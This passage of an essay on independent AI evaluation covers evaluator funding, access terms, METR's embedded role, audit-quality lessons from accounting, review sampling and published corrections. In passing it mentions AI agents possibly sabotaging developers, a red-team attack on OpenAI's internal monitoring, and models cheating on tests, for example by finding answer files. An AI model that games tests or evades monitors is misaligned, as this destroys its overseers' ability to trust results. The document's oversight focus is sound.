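- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
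- Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings, and the auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Overall, auditors falsely recorded about 29% of readings as compliant.

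Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to record a false pass. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned to than at the plants that had hired and paid them. This second result is the most important because it means the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it could see accurate readings. Gujarat later wrote random assignment into its audit rules.

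Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the back-checks.

### What would work with only a few developers

Central payment transfers most easily. Nothing about a fixed fee from a common fund requires hundreds of plants.

Back-checks can be partly applied to AI evaluation. Any competent technician with the right instrument will get roughly the same reading from a chimney, but two good teams can get quite different results from the same model because one found a better way to prompt it. A back-checker can still rescore a random sample of the recorded runs, ask for the same account the evaluator used, and repeat some of the tests.

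Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. Without a true value to compare results against, a fund would end up paying evaluators for agreeing with one another, and an evaluator who found something the others missed would lose money. A fund could instead plant known weaknesses in a test system and reward the teams that find them.

Random assignment gets harder when there are fewer qualified evaluators. With three, a developer would be assigned the same firm about a third of the time. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, because a developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with the next contract. But if only one firm can test for biological weapons risks, random assignment is impossible for those tests.

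The largest difference is legal. A factory in Gujarat could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could close it down, whereas a developer that volunteers for an assigned evaluator can withdraw if it dislikes the one it is assigned. Any version of the Gujarat system for AI would need either a legal duty or a binding contract that developers sign before they know who will test them.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

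Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the Gujarat payment system. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each of the top companies would pay between $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and move each assessor to another company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

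Their main example of the danger is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and it missed or ignored one of the largest frauds in American business.

The fund would protect an evaluator well against a single developer that wanted to punish it for a bad report, but less well against all the developers together. If the fund published three embarrassing assessments in a row, its contributors could all give less the following year. This risk is more than theoretical because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the first money should come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers. Fixing contributions for five years would reduce the risk, and a compulsory levy would reduce it further.

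The fund might have enough money but too few trained evaluators. Four developers paying at those rates would supply $40 million to $200 million a year, but METR was already short of people rather than money. Spending $200 million before there were enough evaluators would mostly push up salaries.

Rotation also has a bigger drawback in AI than in accounting. An evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's internal systems fit together. Each new firm has to learn this from scratch, and adds another group of outsiders who know the company's secrets. Rotating every four or five years therefore seems more sensible than rotating every year.

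The fund can pay for an evaluation, but developers would still control access to their models unless the agreement that set up the fund required them to give every assigned evaluator the same minimum access.

### Who decided what the Frontier Risk Report could reveal

METR's largest exercise so far shows how an evaluator bargains when it has no legal power. In its first *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR assessed the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four developers let METR test internal models, read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review non-public evidence.

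METR hired the law firm Neal & Leroy to negotiate the terms. Neal & Leroy (2026) described agreements under which METR prepared a private report for each company as well as the public one. Each company could approve or refuse the release of its own non-public evidence, but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. A company could also withdraw without METR announcing it.

These terms brought four competitors into one study, which nobody had managed before, and the companies probably would not have joined on stricter terms. But each term has a drawback. If a company may choose which evidence is published, it can release only the reassuring parts. METR can still conclude that there is cause for concern, but readers will see less of the supporting evidence than METR did.

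The term that lets companies withdraw silently is the worst one for readers. If five companies joined a study and the one with the most alarming private report left a week before publication, the public report would cover only the other four. Every sentence in it could be true, and the industry would still look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in May 2026, but the terms would have barred METR from telling anyone if it had. METR could fix this by naming all participants at the start, so that readers would notice a withdrawal even if the reason stayed private.

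OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors contain similar terms. According to excerpts the company published in 2025, assessors could publish their findings after OpenAI had reviewed the text for confidential information and factual accuracy. OpenAI also said that it offers to pay its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Checking facts before publication is normal and often useful, since the developer will catch real mistakes. But "factual accuracy" is a wider ground for objection than confidentiality, and a developer could delay publication until after the launch by continuing to dispute a finding. Letting the evaluator publish after a deadline of, say, ten working days, with the developer's objections attached, would remove most of this risk.

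### Epoch AI and the late disclosure about FrontierMath

A confidentiality clause can also hide the relationship between an evaluator and a company. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had written to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored around 2%.

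OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors from the beginning.

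Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the o3 score may well have been legitimate. But readers in December could not judge this for themselves, because the clause had prevented disclosure of the one fact that would have led them to question the score. An evaluator has the most power to refuse such a clause before it signs, while the developer still wants the benchmark.

Epoch now publishes a dated list of donations of $70,000 or more and gives the purpose of some of them. This is good practice, but a list of donors may not cover a benchmark that a developer commissions. Evaluation firms should disclose such a commission on the benchmark and beside every score.

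An evaluator also relies less on the developer's promises if the developer can't see its test questions. MINT Research reported on a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind in which, according to the Google researchers involved, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

METR had wanted firmer terms for years. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. It wrote that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access, which METR did not yet have.

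On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that OpenAI would follow. An embedded evaluator can look around instead of having to guess which documents to request.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions and limits on access.

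The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started. The company wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is creating three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, used by SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
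| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can dispute in public |
| Highest, used by METR | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | The evaluator, subject to similar redactions |

Anthropic has given METR the best terms that any developer has announced. It gave up its veto over what METR publishes on risks, incidents and company practices. It may require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

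Reuters listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as still off limits to METR. Withholding the first two is easy to defend. Withholding architecture is harder to defend, because a change in a model's design can determine whether people can read its reasoning at all, and METR's assessments depend heavily on reading it. One person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that such information often causes disputes, since a company may regard it as vital intellectual property and an evaluator may need it to judge the risk.

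SecureBio's position is weaker. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review. Even without a threat, the reviewers may be tempted to soften their findings because the company they are reviewing will make that decision. Anthropic could remove this temptation by publishing its conditions for granting more access and freer publication, none of which should concern the findings.

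Anthropic compared the scheme with banking, where supervisors keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November included Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as well as METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the choice of partners and thought the investigations valuable. But he argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September because they did not provide for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took that as a sign that the company was retreating from it, though he hoped the first phase would lead to something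 stronger. His reading looks right so far. Nobody could enforce a promise made in a social media post, and OpenAI could meet the weaker promise in the accord instead.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator working inside a developer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

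OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about why they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote that a manager told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

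OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In its first statement, OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed this (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The company also said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leadership, which asked it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion with them.

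No outsider has seen the evidence, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and an employee can break a rule that managers enforce only against people who annoy them.

The effect on evaluators may be much the same either way. CNBC quoted Balesni as saying that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an evaluator could have access to OpenAI's offices and many of its documents and still find employees unwilling to talk to her. The private interviews METR asked for the following week would help. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before the work starts, would also help, because employees who followed it could prove that they had.

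Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull away from METR. This has not happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR was also among the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November. Public attention may have helped, since breaking with METR in those weeks would have looked terrible.

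### Goodwill and the demand for regulation

Some of the people most worried about AI think the whole arrangement does harm. They argue that evaluators cannot be independent of companies that decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Fear of losing access, they say, keeps evaluators from criticising developers in public. They add that the two sides share friends, former employers and job prospects.

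The critics' deeper complaint is that evaluation reverses the burden of proof. They think the makers of a technology that might kill a great many people should have to show that it is safe. Instead, development continues unless an outsider can demonstrate a danger, and even then there may be no law requiring anyone to stop. They add that testing takes talented people and donors' money that could have gone into campaigning for such a law.

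Evaluators concede some of this. Barnes said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that she would not describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements had left METR without formal permission to raise an alarm. The argument for continuing is that lawmakers cannot require a test nobody knows how to run. On this view, a trusted and rather boring group of experts should build the methods now and explain the findings neutrally, so that governments can use this work when they are ready to act.

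An evaluator that depends on a developer can publish a harsh finding about it and keep its access. In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any evaluator had had before. This case doesn't prove much about other companies, and nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make.

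The evidence on regulation is mixed. Evaluators have taken part in lawmaking. METR has answered several government consultations and testified to the Senate, and MINT Research notes that AVERI endorsed the bill behind Illinois's audit requirement. But the critics have a stronger case in Washington. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reported, and his accord leaves outside evaluation voluntary. He had no plans for binding rules and might have had none even without evaluators, but their existence gave him an alternative to offer.

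## Direct control: review, training and sign-off inside one firm

Even with good terms from a developer, a report is correct only if the evaluator's staff choose suitable tests, run them properly and word the findings fairly. A firm that employs all of these people can decide who checks whose work and hold back every report until a particular person has approved it.

### One engagement from acceptance to correction

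Suppose a developer asks an evaluation firm with 40 staff to test whether an unreleased model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer offers 15 working days of access and plans to launch the model a week later. The table shows one way to divide the decisions. The job titles matter less than having one named person make each decision and leave a dated record of it.

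| Step | Decision | Person responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Are the time, access and publication terms good enough, and does anyone have a conflict of interest? | Head of engagements | Signed acceptance form and conflict declarations |
| Scope | Which claim will the test examine, and what will it leave out? | Lead evaluator | One-page statement sent to the developer |
| Written protocol | Which tests, how many runs, and what counts as success? | Methods lead | Dated protocol and a log of changes |
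| Test validation | Do the tasks work, and is the scoring right? | Test engineer | Trial results and a list of broken tasks |
| Execution | Which runs should the team restart, exclude or rescore? | Lead evaluator | All run logs, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Independent review | Does the evidence support the findings? | Engagement quality reviewer | The reviewer's own notes and written approval or refusal |
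| Factual comments | Which of the developer's corrections should the firm accept? | Lead evaluator, with the reviewer's agreement | Each comment and the reply to it |
| Sign-off | Should the firm release the report? | Research director, after the reviewer approves | Signed release form with any dissent attached |
| Publication | Does the public text match the approved one, apart from agreed redactions? | Publications editor | Final text, redactions and date |
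| Correction | Does an error change the findings, and do other reports share it? | Quality manager | Public correction log |

Fifteen days of access is less than the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1, so the head of engagements has to choose at the start between refusing the work and accepting a narrower test. If the developer later cuts the access to ten days, she should make the decision again, rather than the lead evaluator, who will already have worked on the project for a week and will want to finish it.

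A narrower test needs a precise question. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises them to decide why they are testing before they choose any tests. They should then define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have left out. In 15 days, the team in the example can test whether the model breaks into a small, poorly defended network, but it cannot establish that the model is safe to release.

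The team writes the protocol before it sees any results, so nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. Some changes to the protocol are legitimate, such as when a prompt confuses the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording what the team changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The test engineer then tries the tasks, reads some of the output, and checks that the model cannot reach real computers from the test network.

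METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an unusually full account of how METR runs tests. Staff first try a model on a small set of tasks and choose the software that gives the model its tools. They then launch six runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take around a day, but equipment fails and some tasks need repair. Staff and automated searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people check the flagged runs before settling the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

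A process of that length would use up most of the 15 days in the example, so the engagement quality reviewer has to start early. She can approve the protocol before testing begins and read runs as they finish, as long as she stays out of the team's decisions. She should choose the sample of runs herself, because a lead evaluator will tend to pick tidy ones.

Accounting firms have long used such reviewers. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* describes the reviewer as a qualified practitioner who objectively evaluates the significant judgements and conclusions. Ryan Wolfe, chief accountant in the enforcement division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that auditing a public company without one is a classic "fundamental failure".

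The developer sees the draft next. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. The firm therefore has to separate factual corrections from disagreements with its findings. If the developer points out that the report gives the wrong number of runs, the lead evaluator should fix it. But if the developer wants "serious weakness" changed to "area for improvement", the firm can keep its wording and print the objection beside it. The reviewer needs to see the versions before and after the developer's comments, or a team could soften the report after she has approved it.

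METR's rule is to publish a time horizon estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. The rule does not specify who makes that second judgment. In a small group everyone probably knows, but a firm with 60 engagements a year should write the name down.

The firm remains responsible for its findings after publication. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. If the developer in the example gives the model new tools a month after launch, readers should already be able to tell from the report that the finding no longer covers the model.

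### Turning the steps into a firm-wide system

A firm can complete all these forms for each engagement and still make the same mistake 60 times. Audit firms therefore have to manage quality across the whole business as well as within each audit.

The main international rules are in International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which has applied since December 2022. Under ISQM 1, a firm sets objectives for the quality of its work, identifies what could stop it from meeting them, and designs a response to each risk. It then checks whether the responses work, looks for the causes of failures and fixes them. At least once a year, the person ultimately responsible for this system must conclude whether it gives reasonable assurance of good work.

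An evaluator could apply this to cheating by models. Its objective is to count only genuine successes, and the risk is that staff accept a run in which the model found the answer file. In response, the firm has someone read every unexpectedly successful run. To monitor that response, a second person rereads 5% of the accepted runs. Suppose she finds three missed cheats, all in cybersecurity tests, and learns that staff on those tests had never been taught to read network logs. The firm would train them, then check its earlier cybersecurity reports.

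QC 1000 is the American counterpart, written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit regulator that Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, approved the standard in its *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024). QC 1000 replaces standards that the accountants' own professional body wrote almost 30 years earlier.

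QC 1000 follows the same cycle of risks and responses but requires more reporting to the regulator. According to the SEC, each firm that performs audits under PCAOB rules must evaluate its system every year and report the result to the PCAOB, and key people at the firm must certify it. Signing that certificate makes it harder for a senior partner to deny responsibility for quality later.

QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than originally planned, because the PCAOB (2025) postponed it to give firms more time. Many firms still objected to the detail. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) reports that most commenters wanted the PCAOB to adopt ISQM 1 or move closer to it, and that some thought QC 1000's stricter rules raised costs without a matching improvement in audits.

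In September, the PCAOB (2026) kept its separate standard but relaxed parts of it. Firms may now give certain quality-control roles to outsiders or split them among several people, which would also suit an evaluator too small to have a quality department. A firm that finds a flaw in one audit must look for similar flaws elsewhere only if that flaw left, or could have left, the auditor with too little evidence or a wrong conclusion. This limit is sensible for evaluators too, since a scoring error justifies reopening 59 other reports and a misspelt model name doesn't.

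### The outside check that the PCAOB dropped

The 2024 version of QC 1000 also required any audit firm that audited more than 100 listed or similar companies a year to appoint at least one independent person to examine how the firm judged its own quality system. Bramwell (2025), in *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*, reported that 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms had reached that threshold in 2023.

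The PCAOB removed this requirement in September 2026, before it took effect. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. The largest firms must still follow QC 1000 from December, but without the outside check.

The debate over the change is directly relevant to evaluators. Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that some firms had struggled to find qualified people for the outside role. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, had the more basic objection that the outsider might prefer keeping her job to challenging the firm, because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate her and could remove her. He thought a true safeguard would need independent control over her appointment, pay and removal, which would be hard to arrange in a private firm.

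Investors' representatives wanted to keep the check. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors argued that the PCAOB had overstated the cost by comparing this narrow job with a seat on the board of a large public company. He also thought the PCAOB had overlooked a reason to keep the check, since private equity firms were buying into accounting firms. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, voted for the amendments as a whole but regretted this one. The PCAOB had considered keeping the check for the five firms with more than 500 such clients, and Botic doubted that they would find it too expensive or difficult.

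Logothetis was right about the weakness, but it is also a reason to strengthen the role. An evaluator could let its board choose an outside reviewer for a fixed three-year term, agree her pay at the start, and allow her to publish a short yearly opinion. The chief executive would then have little power to reward or punish her. A non-profit evaluator may find this easier than an accounting partnership, because its board is already legally separate from its managers.

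### How Arthur Andersen overruled its specialists on Enron

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had capable internal reviewers. The technical specialists in its Professional Standards Group advised auditors on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a partner in the group, objected several times from 1999 to how Enron accounted for complicated deals, including deals with partnerships that Enron's own finance chief ran.

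Andersen treated the specialists' opinions as advice, so David Duncan, the lead partner on Enron, could overrule them with the support of local managers. Press accounts in 2002 described Andersen as unusual among the large firms in allowing this.

One dispute concerned four financial vehicles known as the Raptors, which were supposed to absorb losses on Enron's investments. By late 2000, two of them no longer had enough value to do so. Enron wanted to pool the four so that the stronger ones could cover the weaker ones and the company could avoid reporting a large loss. The specialists advised that the accounting rules did not permit this, but Duncan's team accepted the pooling.

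Some of the team's memos even recorded Bass as agreeing with accounting treatments that he had opposed. Andersen staff corrected several of these memos in October 2001, when Enron was already collapsing. Andersen had removed Bass from Enron work in March 2001, after Enron's chief accounting officer complained about him.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002.

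More expertise would not have helped Andersen much, since Bass had already found problems. He needed the power to stop the accounts from going out with Andersen's approval, and protection from the people who earned Enron's fees. An evaluation firm can provide both by following four rules:

- The research director cannot release a report without the reviewer's written approval.
- Only the board can remove a reviewer from an engagement, and it must record why.
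- Nobody who manages the relationship with the developer has any say in the reviewer's pay or promotion.
- The reviewer writes her own entry in the file, so that nobody else can record an agreement she did not give.

The third rule matters even at an evaluator that takes no fees, because the people who negotiate access have a similar reason to keep a developer happy. At METR, Painter leads dealings with developers, but Barnes runs the organisation and oversees the technical team, so she would probably hear both sides of any dispute.

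An overcautious reviewer with a veto could also hold back an urgent warning until the model is already on sale. The firm should therefore let the lead evaluator appeal to two senior colleagues who don't work with the developer, and require them to answer within two working days. If they overrule the reviewer, the firm should publish her objection with the report. Duncan would have found it much harder to override Bass if Enron's shareholders could have read his objections.

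### What happened to audit quality when offices grew

The best evidence on growth also comes from accounting. Each large audit firm has many offices that follow the same rules, so researchers can compare its busy offices with its quiet ones.

In *Growing Pains*, Bills, Swanquist and Whited (2016) studied 17,062 company-years of audits from 2005 to 2010. They expected rapid growth to strain an office's staff temporarily. They measured audit quality partly by absolute discretionary accruals, the portion of reported profit that comes from management's estimates and is not explained by the company's ordinary business. Large discretionary accruals in either direction suggest that the auditor allowed management too much leeway. These accruals were larger among clients of offices whose workload had risen over the previous year, and greater growth in audit work was consistently associated with lower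 audit quality.

Larger audit offices seem to do better audits. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found this pattern in 6,568 company-years from 2003 to 2005, covering 285 offices of the four largest firms. One likely reason is that larger offices have more experience. They also depend less on any one client. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, found the same pattern among American companies between 2000 and 2005, after allowing for the size of the whole firm.

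A firm may also move a client from one of its offices to another, which allows a more direct comparison. *An Examination of Audit Quality Surrounding Within-Firm Engagement Office Changes* measured quality by unusual accruals and by restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. Quality fell when clients moved to a smaller office but did not clearly improve when they moved to a larger one. The decline came mainly where the new office was losing public clients. Audit quality can therefore suffer in a shrinking office as well as a growing one, perhaps because a shrinking office loses its best people.

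Choudhary, in *The Impact of National Office Governance on Audit Quality*, found that clients were less likely to restate their accounts if their audit office was close to the firm's national office. She also used frequent direct flights as a measure of closeness, because a new air route can bring two offices closer for reasons unrelated to audit quality. Her explanation is that nearby offices get more monitoring and technical help.

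These studies are consistent with each other if experience improves the work but fast growth temporarily spreads that experience too thin. An evaluation firm that does 60 engagements a year may eventually do better work than one that does six, but its quality is most at risk in the year it grows from six to 60. Vals AI, whose team tripled in six months, is closer to that position than METR is.

None of this proves that growth would affect an AI evaluator in the same way. Growth was not randomly assigned, so an office may have grown by taking on riskier clients whose accounts would have looked worse anyway. Accruals are also an indirect measure of an auditor's work, and a change in them can't be converted into a number of bad AI evaluations. Still, the direction of the finding gives a firm a reason to consider limiting new engagements each quarter to the number its existing reviewers can handle,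 instead of accepting the work and then looking for reviewers.

### How many of the 60 reports to check

The founder in the earlier example has time for 12 full reviews a year. If six of her firm's 60 reports are seriously flawed and she picks 12 at random, she has about a 75% chance of picking at least one flawed report. The chance that she misses all six is about 25%, which is the number of ways to choose 12 reports from the 54 sound ones divided by the number of ways to choose 12 from all 60.

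She reviews a fifth of the reports, so on average she finds 1.2 of the six flawed ones and misses 4.8. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to review 23 reports.

The calculation also assumes that she never overlooks a flaw in a report she reviews. If she notices a serious flaw four times out of five, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 66%, and about five go undetected on average.

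She may do better by choosing the riskiest reports. Warning signs include a very short period of access, a new lead evaluator, a test the firm has not used before and a result that surprised the team. Suppose 15 of the 60 reports have such signs, including four of the six flawed ones.

| How she chooses 12 reports | Flawed reports found on average | Flawed reports that escape | Chance of finding at least one |
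|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.2 | 4.8 | 75% |
| All from the 15 risky ones | 3.2 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Nine from the risky ones, three from the rest | 2.5 | 3.5 | 99% |

Choosing only risky reports finds the most flaws here, but it depends on her knowing what a risky report looks like. If only one of the six flawed reports were among the 15, she would find 0.8 on average, fewer than by choosing at random. She would also never learn of her mistake, because she would never open the other 45. The mixed method gives up some detections to test her idea of risk. It also means no team can be certain its report will go unread.

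Even the best method in the table misses nearly half of the flawed reports. To do much better, the firm needs an engagement quality reviewer on all 60 reports. If each review took 40 hours, half as long as one of the founder's full reviews, the total would be 2,400 hours a year. The founder has 1,000 hours a year for reviewing, so the firm would need two or three people with as much review time as she has. If they caught 70% of serious flaws, 1.8 flawed reports would remain, and the founder's 12 random reviews would reduce that to about 1.4. Her reviews would also show her which reviewers were missing flaws. Government inspectors use samples of audit files for a similar purpose.

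### METR's and Epoch's corrections

A firm can review every engagement and still miss an error that all of them share. METR found such an error in its best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

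p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half. The correct procedure is to choose the h and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks.

METR's software also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularisation, deliberately to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reached the halfway mark at a longer task, so they looked more capable than they were. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the effect on recent models at up to 20%, enough to turn an eight-hour horizon into a ten-hour one.

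A reviewer who checks one model's evaluation would probably miss an error in software shared across evaluations. The runs and scores could all be right, and the final figure would look consistent with those for other models because the same software produced them all. An evaluation firm should therefore assign a reviewer to each shared tool as well as to each engagement, and have the tool's reviewer test it on invented data with a known answer.

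METR fixed the software error on 3 March 2026 and added a dated line to the public list of updates on its results page. On 20 March it published a longer explanation that compared the old and new figures for every model. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among the group's published work, which shows staff that finding a mistake counts as an achievement. METR did not explain who found the error or how. That information would have helped other evaluators decide which checks are worth paying for.

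The March explanation also covered choices that were reasonable but made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but just over seven hours when METR left out the publicly available ones. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR thought the high scores were probably genuine and that a few tasks had a large effect.

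This swing is twice the largest effect of the software error, but there was nothing to correct. Reviewers need to distinguish mistakes from debatable choices, because the firm should correct a mistake everywhere it occurs, but explain a debatable choice and show readers what result the alternative would give.

Outsiders can help with both if they have the material. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used the public data to fit a different statistical model. A statistician who works with METR replied, agreeing with part of the method and saying they had recently built a similar model. Most evaluators cannot publish everything, since a public test soon becomes useless, but many could publish their analysis code.

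On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the FrontierMath test, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level went from 50 problems to 43. Mathematicians had reviewed the original problems, and second reviews of a small random sample had suggested that roughly one in ten, or fewer, had a serious error. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, but the difference should still worry anyone who relies on a small sample and a single expert reader.

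Epoch labelled the corrected set version 2, so readers can see that scores on the old and new problems are not directly comparable. If Epoch had replaced the faulty problems without saying so, a model's score could have risen without any change in the model. Other evaluators should number their test versions the same way and include the version with every published score.

### Training reviewers and measuring agreement

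A firm that puts a reviewer on every engagement needs several reviewers who apply the same standard. It can train new employees by having them rescore runs from a finished evaluation without seeing the original decisions, then compare their answers with those of experienced staff. The trainer should also plant some errors, such as a cheating run marked as a success or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence.

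She would next work on live engagements under supervision. The firm could approve her to review one type of test at a time, because someone who is good at spotting a model's deception may know little about biology. Supervision takes experienced people away from their own engagements, which is one reason hiring quickly can lower quality before improving it. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR described whom it had hired but not how it trained them.

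The firm also has to check whether its reviewers agree with one another. When cheating is rare, the percentage of runs on which they give the same answer can be misleadingly high. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 runs and each marks ten as cheating, but they mark only five of the same runs. They give the same answer on 90 runs, though two people who each marked ten runs at random would agree on about 82.

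Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The reviewers disagree about ten of the 15 runs that at least one of them marked as cheating, so the firm should have them discuss those cases and rewrite the guidance before they review anything else.

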